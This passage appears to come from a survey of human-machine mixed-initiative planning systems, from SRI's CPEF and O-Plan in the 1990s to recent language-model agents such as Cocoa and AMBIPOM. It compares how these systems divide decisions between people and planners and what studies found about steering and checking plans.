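In SRI's demonstration, a military plan had two branches for ground forces, one for naval forces, and one for air forces. Someone withdrew permission to use an air base. SIPE-2 found other bases for the aircraft while the ground and naval operations continued. Wilkins and Myers wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously changed such a complex parallel plan while it was running.

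Cypress did not react to the loss of permission until the plan reached the action that needed it. CPEF's assumption monitors could start a repair as soon as the news arrived, which might leave time to redirect the aircraft before they took off.

The five steps in Cypress included no decisions by users, although users could edit a plan before execution began. Wilkins and Myers thought Cypress would probably be most useful in space for tasks without direct human involvement, such as controlling a planetary rover. SRI's next architecture, described in *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture* (Wilkins and Myers, 1996), gave people a larger role and was intended for problems that needed both human and computer experts. CPEF used that architecture's message system and plan store, and added the choice between automatic and advised repair.

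### The air-superiority demonstrations

SRI tested CPEF on plans for gaining control of the air. Its planning operators covered defensive measures, such as patrols over threatened places, and offensive ones, such as attacks on radar stations.

For a demonstration in June 1998, SIPE-2 expanded the plan through 17 levels of detail in less than a minute. The resulting plan had about 2,200 nodes, which represent conditions as well as actions. Myers says CPEF's plans could have as many as 25 levels.

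SRI had written this knowledge for a fictional conflict in the western United States and Mexico. Adapting it to Cyberland took four to five person-days, most of them spent describing the new targets, and the operators needed no changes. This is better evidence that military operators can be reused than SOCAP's air campaign experiment, for which SRI had to write new operators. But both of CPEF's scenarios involved the same kind of campaign.

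SRI could not try CPEF in a real campaign, and the managers of the research programme had not found a suitable simulator, so SRI built its own, SIMFLEX. Myers describes it as "zero-fidelity" because it did not keep track of the simulated world. Users set the chances that an action would succeed, fail or produce no report, and how long the action would take.

This was enough to test whether CPEF reacted to a failure and produced a new plan, but not whether the user's advice was good. If every mission has an 80% chance of success, moving the attacks to Rockatoon doesn't improve their chances, even if the weather is much better there. Someone would have to enter a higher chance for Rockatoon, which would assume that the advice was good.

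The published results are limited. A sample report from the end of the script lists the failed gap, the choice of repair with advice and the result "success". CPEF could evidently accept advice in the middle of a plan and continue with the revised version. Myers does not compare advised repairs with automatic ones, so the results don't show whether advice would have made the campaign go better.

SIMFLEX recorded execution times, failures and repairs, and SRI had intended to use these figures to compare ways of repairing plans. The research programme ended in December 1998, 20 months into a planned three-year project. SRI had scheduled most of its work on user guidance for the third year.

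### What got in the way

Myers blames other problems besides the early ending. Other participants tended to see CPEF as a program for generating plans, when its main purpose was to manage plans as they changed. The June demonstration concentrated on creating a single plan, and the organisers added changes during execution only a few weeks beforehand. Preparing demonstrations and connecting CPEF to other software also took much more of SRI's time than expected.

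The connection worked poorly. SIPE-2 could make a plan in under a minute, but storing one in the programme's shared database took close to 15 minutes, so SRI had to load the plans before the demonstration. The database also stored many actions and conditions as plain text that people could read but other programs could not interpret.

The shared format also had no good way to record why SIPE-2 had chosen an operator or which advice had influenced a decision, so these reasons for the plan were lost. Polyak and Tate thought researchers had neglected this kind of reason the most.

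CPEF's plans also left out detailed resource needs, because SRI had first written the planning knowledge for a system in which a separate scheduler handled them. A plan could therefore require more aircraft than were available. Myers proposed adding rough estimates to catch the worst cases.

SRI had begun to let the planner leave a goal unexpanded until expected information arrived, but had not connected this to the monitors. SRI also planned for CPEF to accept advice about the process of planning. A commander would then have been able to tell CPEF to get new intelligence before planning the flights for one sector, to show three options that traded risk against resources, or, during the campaign, to delay every mission in a sector by 24 hours. Such instructions would have given users control over when CPEF made its decisions, as well as what it decided.

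### Cocoa: editing the plan while an agent works

Agents built on large language models raise a similar problem. They can break a request into steps and carry them out, but many let the user review the plan only before they start or after they finish. Feng, August and colleagues (2024) designed *Cocoa*, a system that lets scientists change the plan while the agent works.

Cocoa puts the plan in an ordinary document. If a researcher wants to compare ways of collecting human feedback, for example, the agent might propose to search for papers, extract the methods and summarise them. The researcher can edit these steps and assign each one to the agent or themselves. They then run the plan one step at a time. If the search misses an important paper, the researcher can add it before the agent extracts any methods. They can also run a step again or change the rest of the plan based on what they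 find.

In CPEF's script, the user gives advice about the plan beforehand and after a failure. Cocoa's users can correct the result of any step, including one that the agent considers successful. This is useful for literature research, because a list of papers can look complete to an agent when an important one is missing.

Feng and colleagues first interviewed nine doctoral students about their own project documents. All nine wanted help finding and understanding papers. They preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves, and some doubted that they would feel ownership of the work if a program made the important decisions. One student said that ideas came from reading and "playing around with things". Automating that step could save time but leave the researcher worse off.

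Feng and colleagues had sixteen researchers compare Cocoa with a chat-based assistant, and found that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer and was no harder to use. Seven researchers also used Cocoa on their own projects for seven days and valued being able to switch between planning steps and carrying them out.

This result is better evidence than SRI's demonstrations because it comes from a comparison with a strong alternative. It also agrees with the earlier experiment on editable steps in data analysis. But neither result shows that the work itself improved, and seven people are too few to show how often the approach would help in everyday research.

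Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment on programming problems in which simple human feedback raised an agent's accuracy from 0% to over 85%. Because the agent solved none of these problems alone, the figure probably overstates how much feedback helps with tasks the agent can already do fairly well.

### How often a person should check

Checking every step takes time, but a late check may mean repeating a lot of work. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent has 12 steps of two minutes each, and a check takes one minute. Each check finds any error since the last one, and the agent then repeats all the steps since that check. If *p* is the chance of an error in each step and the user checks after every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is:

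(12 / *k*) × (2*k* + 1) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

The first part is the number of stretches between checks, the second is the time for one attempt at a stretch, and dividing by (1 − *p*)^*k* allows for repeated attempts.

| Check after every | 1% chance of error per step | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 36 minutes | 38 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 3 steps | 29 minutes | 33 minutes | 55 minutes |
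| 6 steps | 28 minutes | 35 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 12 steps | 28 minutes | 46 minutes | 364 minutes |

The user should check every step of an unreliable agent's work, but with a reliable agent, checking halfway through rather than only at the end makes little difference. A fixed rule such as "always ask" or "ask at the end" will therefore suit some agents and waste a lot of time with others.

The calculation assumes that people notice every error, which becomes less likely if they have to approve dozens of routine steps. It also assumes that the agent can repeat the work. This is reasonable for a literature search, but an aircraft can't undo an attack on the wrong target. The user needs to check irreversible actions beforehand, even if the agent is very reliable and checking takes more time than it saves on average.

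## Who held which decision: the systems compared

A person and a planner have to divide the jobs of stating the goal, proposing a plan, deciding when to check it, judging it, choosing between alternatives, authorizing people to carry it out, and noticing when it needs changing. Developers described nearly all the systems of the 1990s as mixed-initiative, but these systems divided the jobs quite differently.

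### What Burstein and McDermott thought was needed

In 1996 Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott, who chaired the initiative's working group on mixed-initiative planning, published an analysis of what such planning requires. They began by comparing the strengths of people and programs. People are better at formulating the problem, deciding which information matters, estimating uncertain quantities and reasoning visually about space. Programs are better at searching systematically for a plan once someone has defined the task, tracking many interacting constraints and managing large amounts of data.

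If people could finish formulating the problem before the search began, the two would only have to take turns. Since they usually can't, decisions pass back and forth while the plan is still changing. Burstein and McDermott discuss several problems that arise from this, and the systems in the earlier sections ran into most of them:

- Controlling the search. O-Plan could jump to another version of the plan while the user was still thinking about the last one.
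- Sharing a description of the plan. The deployment data in ForMAT recorded where an engineer battalion was going but not what it was for, so users had to add the goals.
- Managing revisions. Seven TRAINS-96 users had a plan that met every goal and then lost it while altering routes.
- Reasoning under uncertainty. CPEF's simulator couldn't estimate the chance that a mission would succeed, so a person had to enter it.
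- Communicating. TRAINS-95 sometimes treated a rejected route as an accepted one.
- Learning from the person. McDermott's own example of the crossed-out aircraft shows how little a program can safely conclude from one edit.

The list of strengths also implies that people should state the goals and supply judgement, while programs propose plans and check the details. The table compares this division of work with what the systems did. "Outside" means that somebody made the decision without the software. Where a system never monitored a plan as it was carried out, "starts repair" refers to changing a plan that failed a check or that the user disliked.

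| System | States the goal | Proposes the plan | Evaluates it | Chooses among options | Authorises execution | Starts repair | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Staff | Staff | Program checks transport; staff judge the rest | Staff | Outside | Staff | Use in a real deployment, without a comparison |
| SOCAP | Officer; program adds a goal for each threat | Program | Program checks for conflicts; officer judges the rest | Officer or program | Outside | Officer or program | Demonstrations |
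| O-Plan | Task assigner | Program, with parts added by the user | Program calculates; task assigner judges | User or program, depending on the settings | Person, through a menu | User or program | Demonstrations |
| Plan steering | Already set by the schedule | Whoever wrote the schedule | Program forecasts trouble; person may also judge | Person, program or both | Plan already running | Person, program or both | Controlled comparison, summarised without figures |
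| TRAINS | User | Program, with cities suggested by the user | Program warns of delays; user judges | User | Outside | User | User trials with measurements |
| TRIPS | User | Program | Program simulates; user judges | User | Outside | User | Informal user trials |
| JADE (Prodigy and ForMAT) | User | User, from stored modules the program finds | User, with reminders from the program | User | Outside | User | User trial against set standards |
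| Advisable Planner | User | Program | Program checks the advice; user judges the rest | Program, within the advice | Outside | User, by changing the advice | Computer experiments without users |
| PASSAT | User | User, with templates and some automated help | Program flags problems; user decides | User | Outside | User | Working prototype |
| CPEF | User | Program | Program tracks actions; user judges the campaign | Program, within the advice | Program switches to repaired plans by itself | User or program | Demonstrations with a simulator |

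People stated the goals in almost all the systems, as the analysis would lead us to expect. In most systems, people and programs shared the evaluation, with the program checking what it could calculate and the person judging the rest.

The systems differed most in who proposed the plan. DART, JADE and PASSAT left most of this work to people, although programs are supposed to be good at it. Burstein and McDermott listed programs as good at search on well-defined tasks, which helps to explain the choice, because PASSAT's developers thought nobody could define a hostage rescue completely enough.

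The table shows who could make each decision, which may differ from who made it on a given day. For example, an officer using SOCAP could choose every operator, but a busy one would probably have left many choices to SIPE-2.

### Who could set the plan in motion

The execution column is nearly empty because most of the systems produced plans for staffs who already had their own chain of command. These systems had no means of acting, so they needed no rules for authorizing action. CPEF came closest to acting, since it could switch to a repaired plan without the user's approval. O-Plan's separate permissions for planning and execution were the more careful design, but Edinburgh implemented only part of them.

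Some current AI safety proposals divide work much as O-Plan did when it separated setting the task, planning and acting. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, some AI systems generate alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited tasks under independent monitoring. O-Plan's designers wanted to fit a military command structure, while Drexler wants to avoid relying on one opaque system that makes plans in secret and acts on them.

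### Guiding the planner or getting help from it

Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, distinguish two kinds of mixed-initiative planning. In one, the automated planner is "in the driver's seat" and people advise it. They put TRAINS in this group, along with MAPGEN (a planning system for NASA's Mars rovers) and Kim and colleagues' experiment on strategies. In the other, which they favour, people make the plan and the planner helps them.

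The distinction matters because each arrangement is prone to different mistakes. Suppose a dispatcher on Pacifica knows that a bridge is too weak for a loaded truck, but the program's data doesn't include this. If the program drafts the plan, it may well send the truck over the bridge, and the dispatcher has to spot the error among dozens of movements. A dispatcher who drafts the plan avoids the bridge. Suppose instead that two flights need the runway at the same time. The program would avoid that conflict in its own draft, but a person might easily create it and would need the program to check for it.

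The second arrangement predates 2020. DART's users wrote their own plans and had the program test them, and PASSAT's users could call on an automated planner for parts of theirs. TRAINS fits only partly in the first group. Its planner drew the routes, but users directed much of the planning by deciding which train to discuss, naming cities along the way and rejecting what they disliked.

Grover and colleagues used an old scale for their own design, RADAR, which helps a fire chief plan the response to a fire. The scale runs from degree 1, where the person does everything, to degree 10, where the computer acts without consulting anyone. They applied it separately to each stage of the work. RADAR is at degree 7 for gathering information, 3 or 4 for choosing actions, and 1 for carrying them out. Calling RADAR simply "mixed-initiative" would hide these differences, as it does for the systems in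 the table.

### Proposing early or refining gradually

SIPE-2 and O-Plan left choices for the person to make during planning, whereas TRAINS and TRIPS proposed complete plans early. This affects how much the person really decides. A user who picks a truck from a list in O-Plan may not be able to see what depends on that choice. With an early proposal, the user sees the consequences immediately, but anything they don't question stays as the program proposed it. A user who objects to three of a plan's 40 movements has in effect accepted the other 37, possibly without considering most of them.

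None of the projects tested whether seeing the machine's plan first biased people towards it, a danger that later research on automation has made more familiar. In a simple test, the experimenters could have asked half of the users to write down their preferred route before the program drew one, then compared the two groups' final plans.

### Steering by goals, by advice or by edits

People can also express the same concern at different levels. The dispatcher who knows about the weak bridge could do one of the following:

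- Edit the plan by replacing the truck on one trip with a helicopter. This has an exact and visible effect, but a later repair might send another loaded truck across the same bridge.
- Advise the planner not to use the bridge for loaded trucks. This covers every trip in the session, including ones that the planner adds later, provided that the operators distinguish loaded trucks from empty ones.
- Change the goal, for instance by asking for everyone to arrive by noon. This doesn't mention the bridge at all, so the planner could meet the new goal and still use it.

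Advice is the best choice here. If the dispatcher had learned instead that the hospital at Delta would close at six, changing the goal would take one sentence, while editing the plan would require working out when every injured person would arrive. The right method depends on whether the person knows something about one step, about a whole class of steps, or about what the plan is for.

More general instructions also give the program more to interpret. A user who edits a plan can see what changed, though not always what the change affects, while a user who gives advice has to trust that the planner has applied it everywhere it should and nowhere else. So a system probably needs all of these methods, and a display of what each instruction changed. O-Plan and PASSAT came closest to offering the full range.

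### Planner support for students making their own plans

Fire chiefs were hard to recruit, so Grover and colleagues built a second program, iPass, to test RADAR's kind of help. It helps graduate students at Arizona State University draw up a plan of study, which they have to do anyway. The plan must include 30 credits, three courses in a specialisation, a committee whose chair works in that area, and a thesis defence in the final semester.

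The program offered two main kinds of help. "Validate" checked whether the conditions for each step held and explained what was wrong, for example that the student had to take Computer Organization before Artificial Intelligence. "Suggest" kept the student's choices in their order and had a planner add whatever would complete the plan. This is similar to completing a plan sketch, except that the program already had the goal.

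Four groups of 13 to 15 people, 56 in all, used different versions: one with neither kind of help, one with validation, one with suggestions, and one with both. Everyone had a button that showed whether the plan was valid, but not why. Each person made two plans for two different imaginary students, with 20 minutes for each.

People who had both validation and suggestions were significantly faster than people who had neither, on both the first plan and the second. Neither validation nor suggestions alone made a significant difference to the time, but the groups were too small to show that either was useless by itself. Many people who had neither never reached a valid plan. Grover and colleagues don't give the number, but this result may be more important than the average times.

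Participants treated the suggestions as drafts. They asked for about four on average, then deleted and added many courses. Grover and colleagues think the planner had missed preferences that nobody had entered. About half of those who had suggestions said they were happy with the final plan, a higher share than in the other groups. This fits the case for early proposals, since an imperfect plan gave people something to correct.

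In their comments, people tended to prefer validation to suggestions because it identified specific errors when they were stuck, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who had both kinds of help mostly asked for suggestions better suited to them. Once the program made valid plans easy to produce, people began to care about the quality of their plans.

The experiment judged the plans only by whether they followed the rules. It had no condition in which the automated planner worked alone, so it can't show what the students contributed. The abstract compares the program's users with "expert human planners" working without support, but only 18 of the 56 participants had ever submitted a plan of study. Still, the study compared people planning with and without a program's help, though on a simpler problem than those SOCAP and O-Plan handled. The developers of those two systems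 never published such a comparison.

### When the person and the planner disagree about the rules

Another feature of RADAR bears on Burstein and McDermott's concern with sharing plans. A suggestion can look wrong to a person because the planner's model of the world differs from theirs. RADAR tries to find a small set of differences that would explain its plan, and the person can accept or reject each one.

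In one example, RADAR's plan includes notifying the fire chiefs before sending out large engines and before sending out rescuers. The commander doesn't think either notification is necessary and asks for an explanation. RADAR reports that its rules require both. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers but rejects the one about engines, and RADAR makes a new plan without the engine notification.

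PASSAT let users override a condition for a particular plan. RADAR treats a disagreement with the user as a possible error in either its own description of the problem or the user's. This helps when neither description is reliable, but it also lets a confident but mistaken commander delete a sound rule.

The student experiment was a poor test of this idea. The rules in iPass differed from the university's own, so the program assumed that the students knew none of them. To keep waiting times short, it also used explanations that were quicker to compute but wordier. Students who received only suggestions asked for an explanation 0.14 times on average, and those who received both kinds of help asked 0.91 times. Grover and colleagues concluded that a program needs a more accurate picture of what each person believes.

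### Steering a language model's plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies similar choices with a planner based on a large language model. Its program, AMBIPOM, breaks a question into steps and assigns each one to an agent for coding, mathematics, web search or common-sense reasoning. It displays the plan as a diagram, with arrows showing where one step uses another's result.

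Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each worked on eight questions, such as the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. They started from a plan that could contain errors and had to correct it and get the right answer. They did four questions with each of two versions of the program, and about half began with each version.

Both versions let people comment on the whole plan and edit steps and arrows by hand. The fuller version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps by hand or with the language model's help. The experiment therefore compared having fewer ways to steer the plan with having more. Everyone could both edit and give feedback, so the evidence on editing versus feedback comes from participants' ratings.

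More ways of steering did not lead to better plans. Participants answered about 71% of the questions correctly with the basic version and 63% with the fuller one, a difference of four answers out of 52. They took just over eight minutes per question with either version. The researchers had expected the fuller version to do better. The sample is too small to show that it did worse.

People found the diagram easier to edit with the fuller version, rating the effort at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the basic one. In both versions, comments took less effort than edits but matched people's intentions less well. With the basic version, comments scored 5.6 for this match and edits scored 6.4. Some participants thought it was risky to ask for a new version of the whole plan, because the model might damage parts that were already right.

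People combined the methods, often making a broad change with a comment and then correcting the details by hand. Nobody chose manual editing as their favourite method overall, but people still used it when they wanted precise control. This supports O-Plan's decision to let people work on a plan at several levels. It also suggests that a study comparing "edits" with "feedback" as if users had to pick one would miss how they combine the two.

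Of the 178 comments, 169 told the program what to do, such as split a certain step, and only nine described a problem and left the solution open. Cox and Zhang had found that many people did better when they steered by goals, but these participants mostly steered by steps, perhaps because the diagram showed them the steps or because most were experienced users of language models. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they measured different things, but a display can evidently encourage one kind of steering over another.

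He and colleagues also noticed that people checked less carefully as the session went on. Tired participants accepted plausible results that they would have examined earlier, while their trust in the model's merges and splits grew. In the table above, the person judges whatever the program can't calculate, which gives little protection if the person has stopped looking closely. The short demonstrations of the 1990s would not have revealed this problem.

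### Changing part of a plan or all of it

A second experiment tested the language model without users. He and colleagues took 200 correct plans, damaged them in 1,150 ways and gave the model an instruction for undoing each change. For the arithmetic problems, they also carried out the repaired plans to see whether the answers were right:

| How the model revised the plan | Correct after adding a missing step | Correct after rewording a step | Correct overall |
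|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrote a selected part and saw only that part | 13% | 90% | 55% |
| Rewrote a selected part but saw the whole plan | 38% | 88% | 66% |
| Produced a list of edits for the program to apply | 27% | 91% | 55% |

These percentages exclude revisions that the program could not use. The exclusion matters most for the lists of edits, since 53 of 250 contained an invalid step. If those 53 count as failures, the last method was right about 44% of the time.

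Changing only part of the plan worked well for rewording a step but badly for adding one. A new step usually needs results from other steps and has to pass its own result on, so the model has to get the connections right as well as the step. In a list of edits, one early mistake can also spoil the edits that follow, but the list gives the user a record of each change, which a rewritten plan doesn't.

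TRIPS and CPEF both tried to keep plans stable, but these results make the case for doing so less clear. Limiting the model to a selected part of the plan guaranteed that the rest stayed the same. But when the model rewrote the whole plan, it still left at least 97% of the steps outside that part unchanged on average for every kind of repair. The limit therefore added little stability, and it greatly reduced accuracy.

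The older planners had an advantage in checking repairs. When SIPE-2 repaired part of a plan, it could test the conditions written into its operators. AMBIPOM checked only whether the new part had the right inputs and outputs, so a part could pass the check and still produce the wrong answer. He et al. recommend showing users a preview of each change and warning them about broken connections. This would help with mismatches that a program can detect, but someone would still have to notice when a correctly connected step did the wrong thing.

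The planner in these experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and newer models may be much better at changing part of a plan. The damaged plans were also artificial, and each came with a clear instruction for repairing it. A dispatcher who can see that a plan is wrong but not yet why would have a harder job than the model did.
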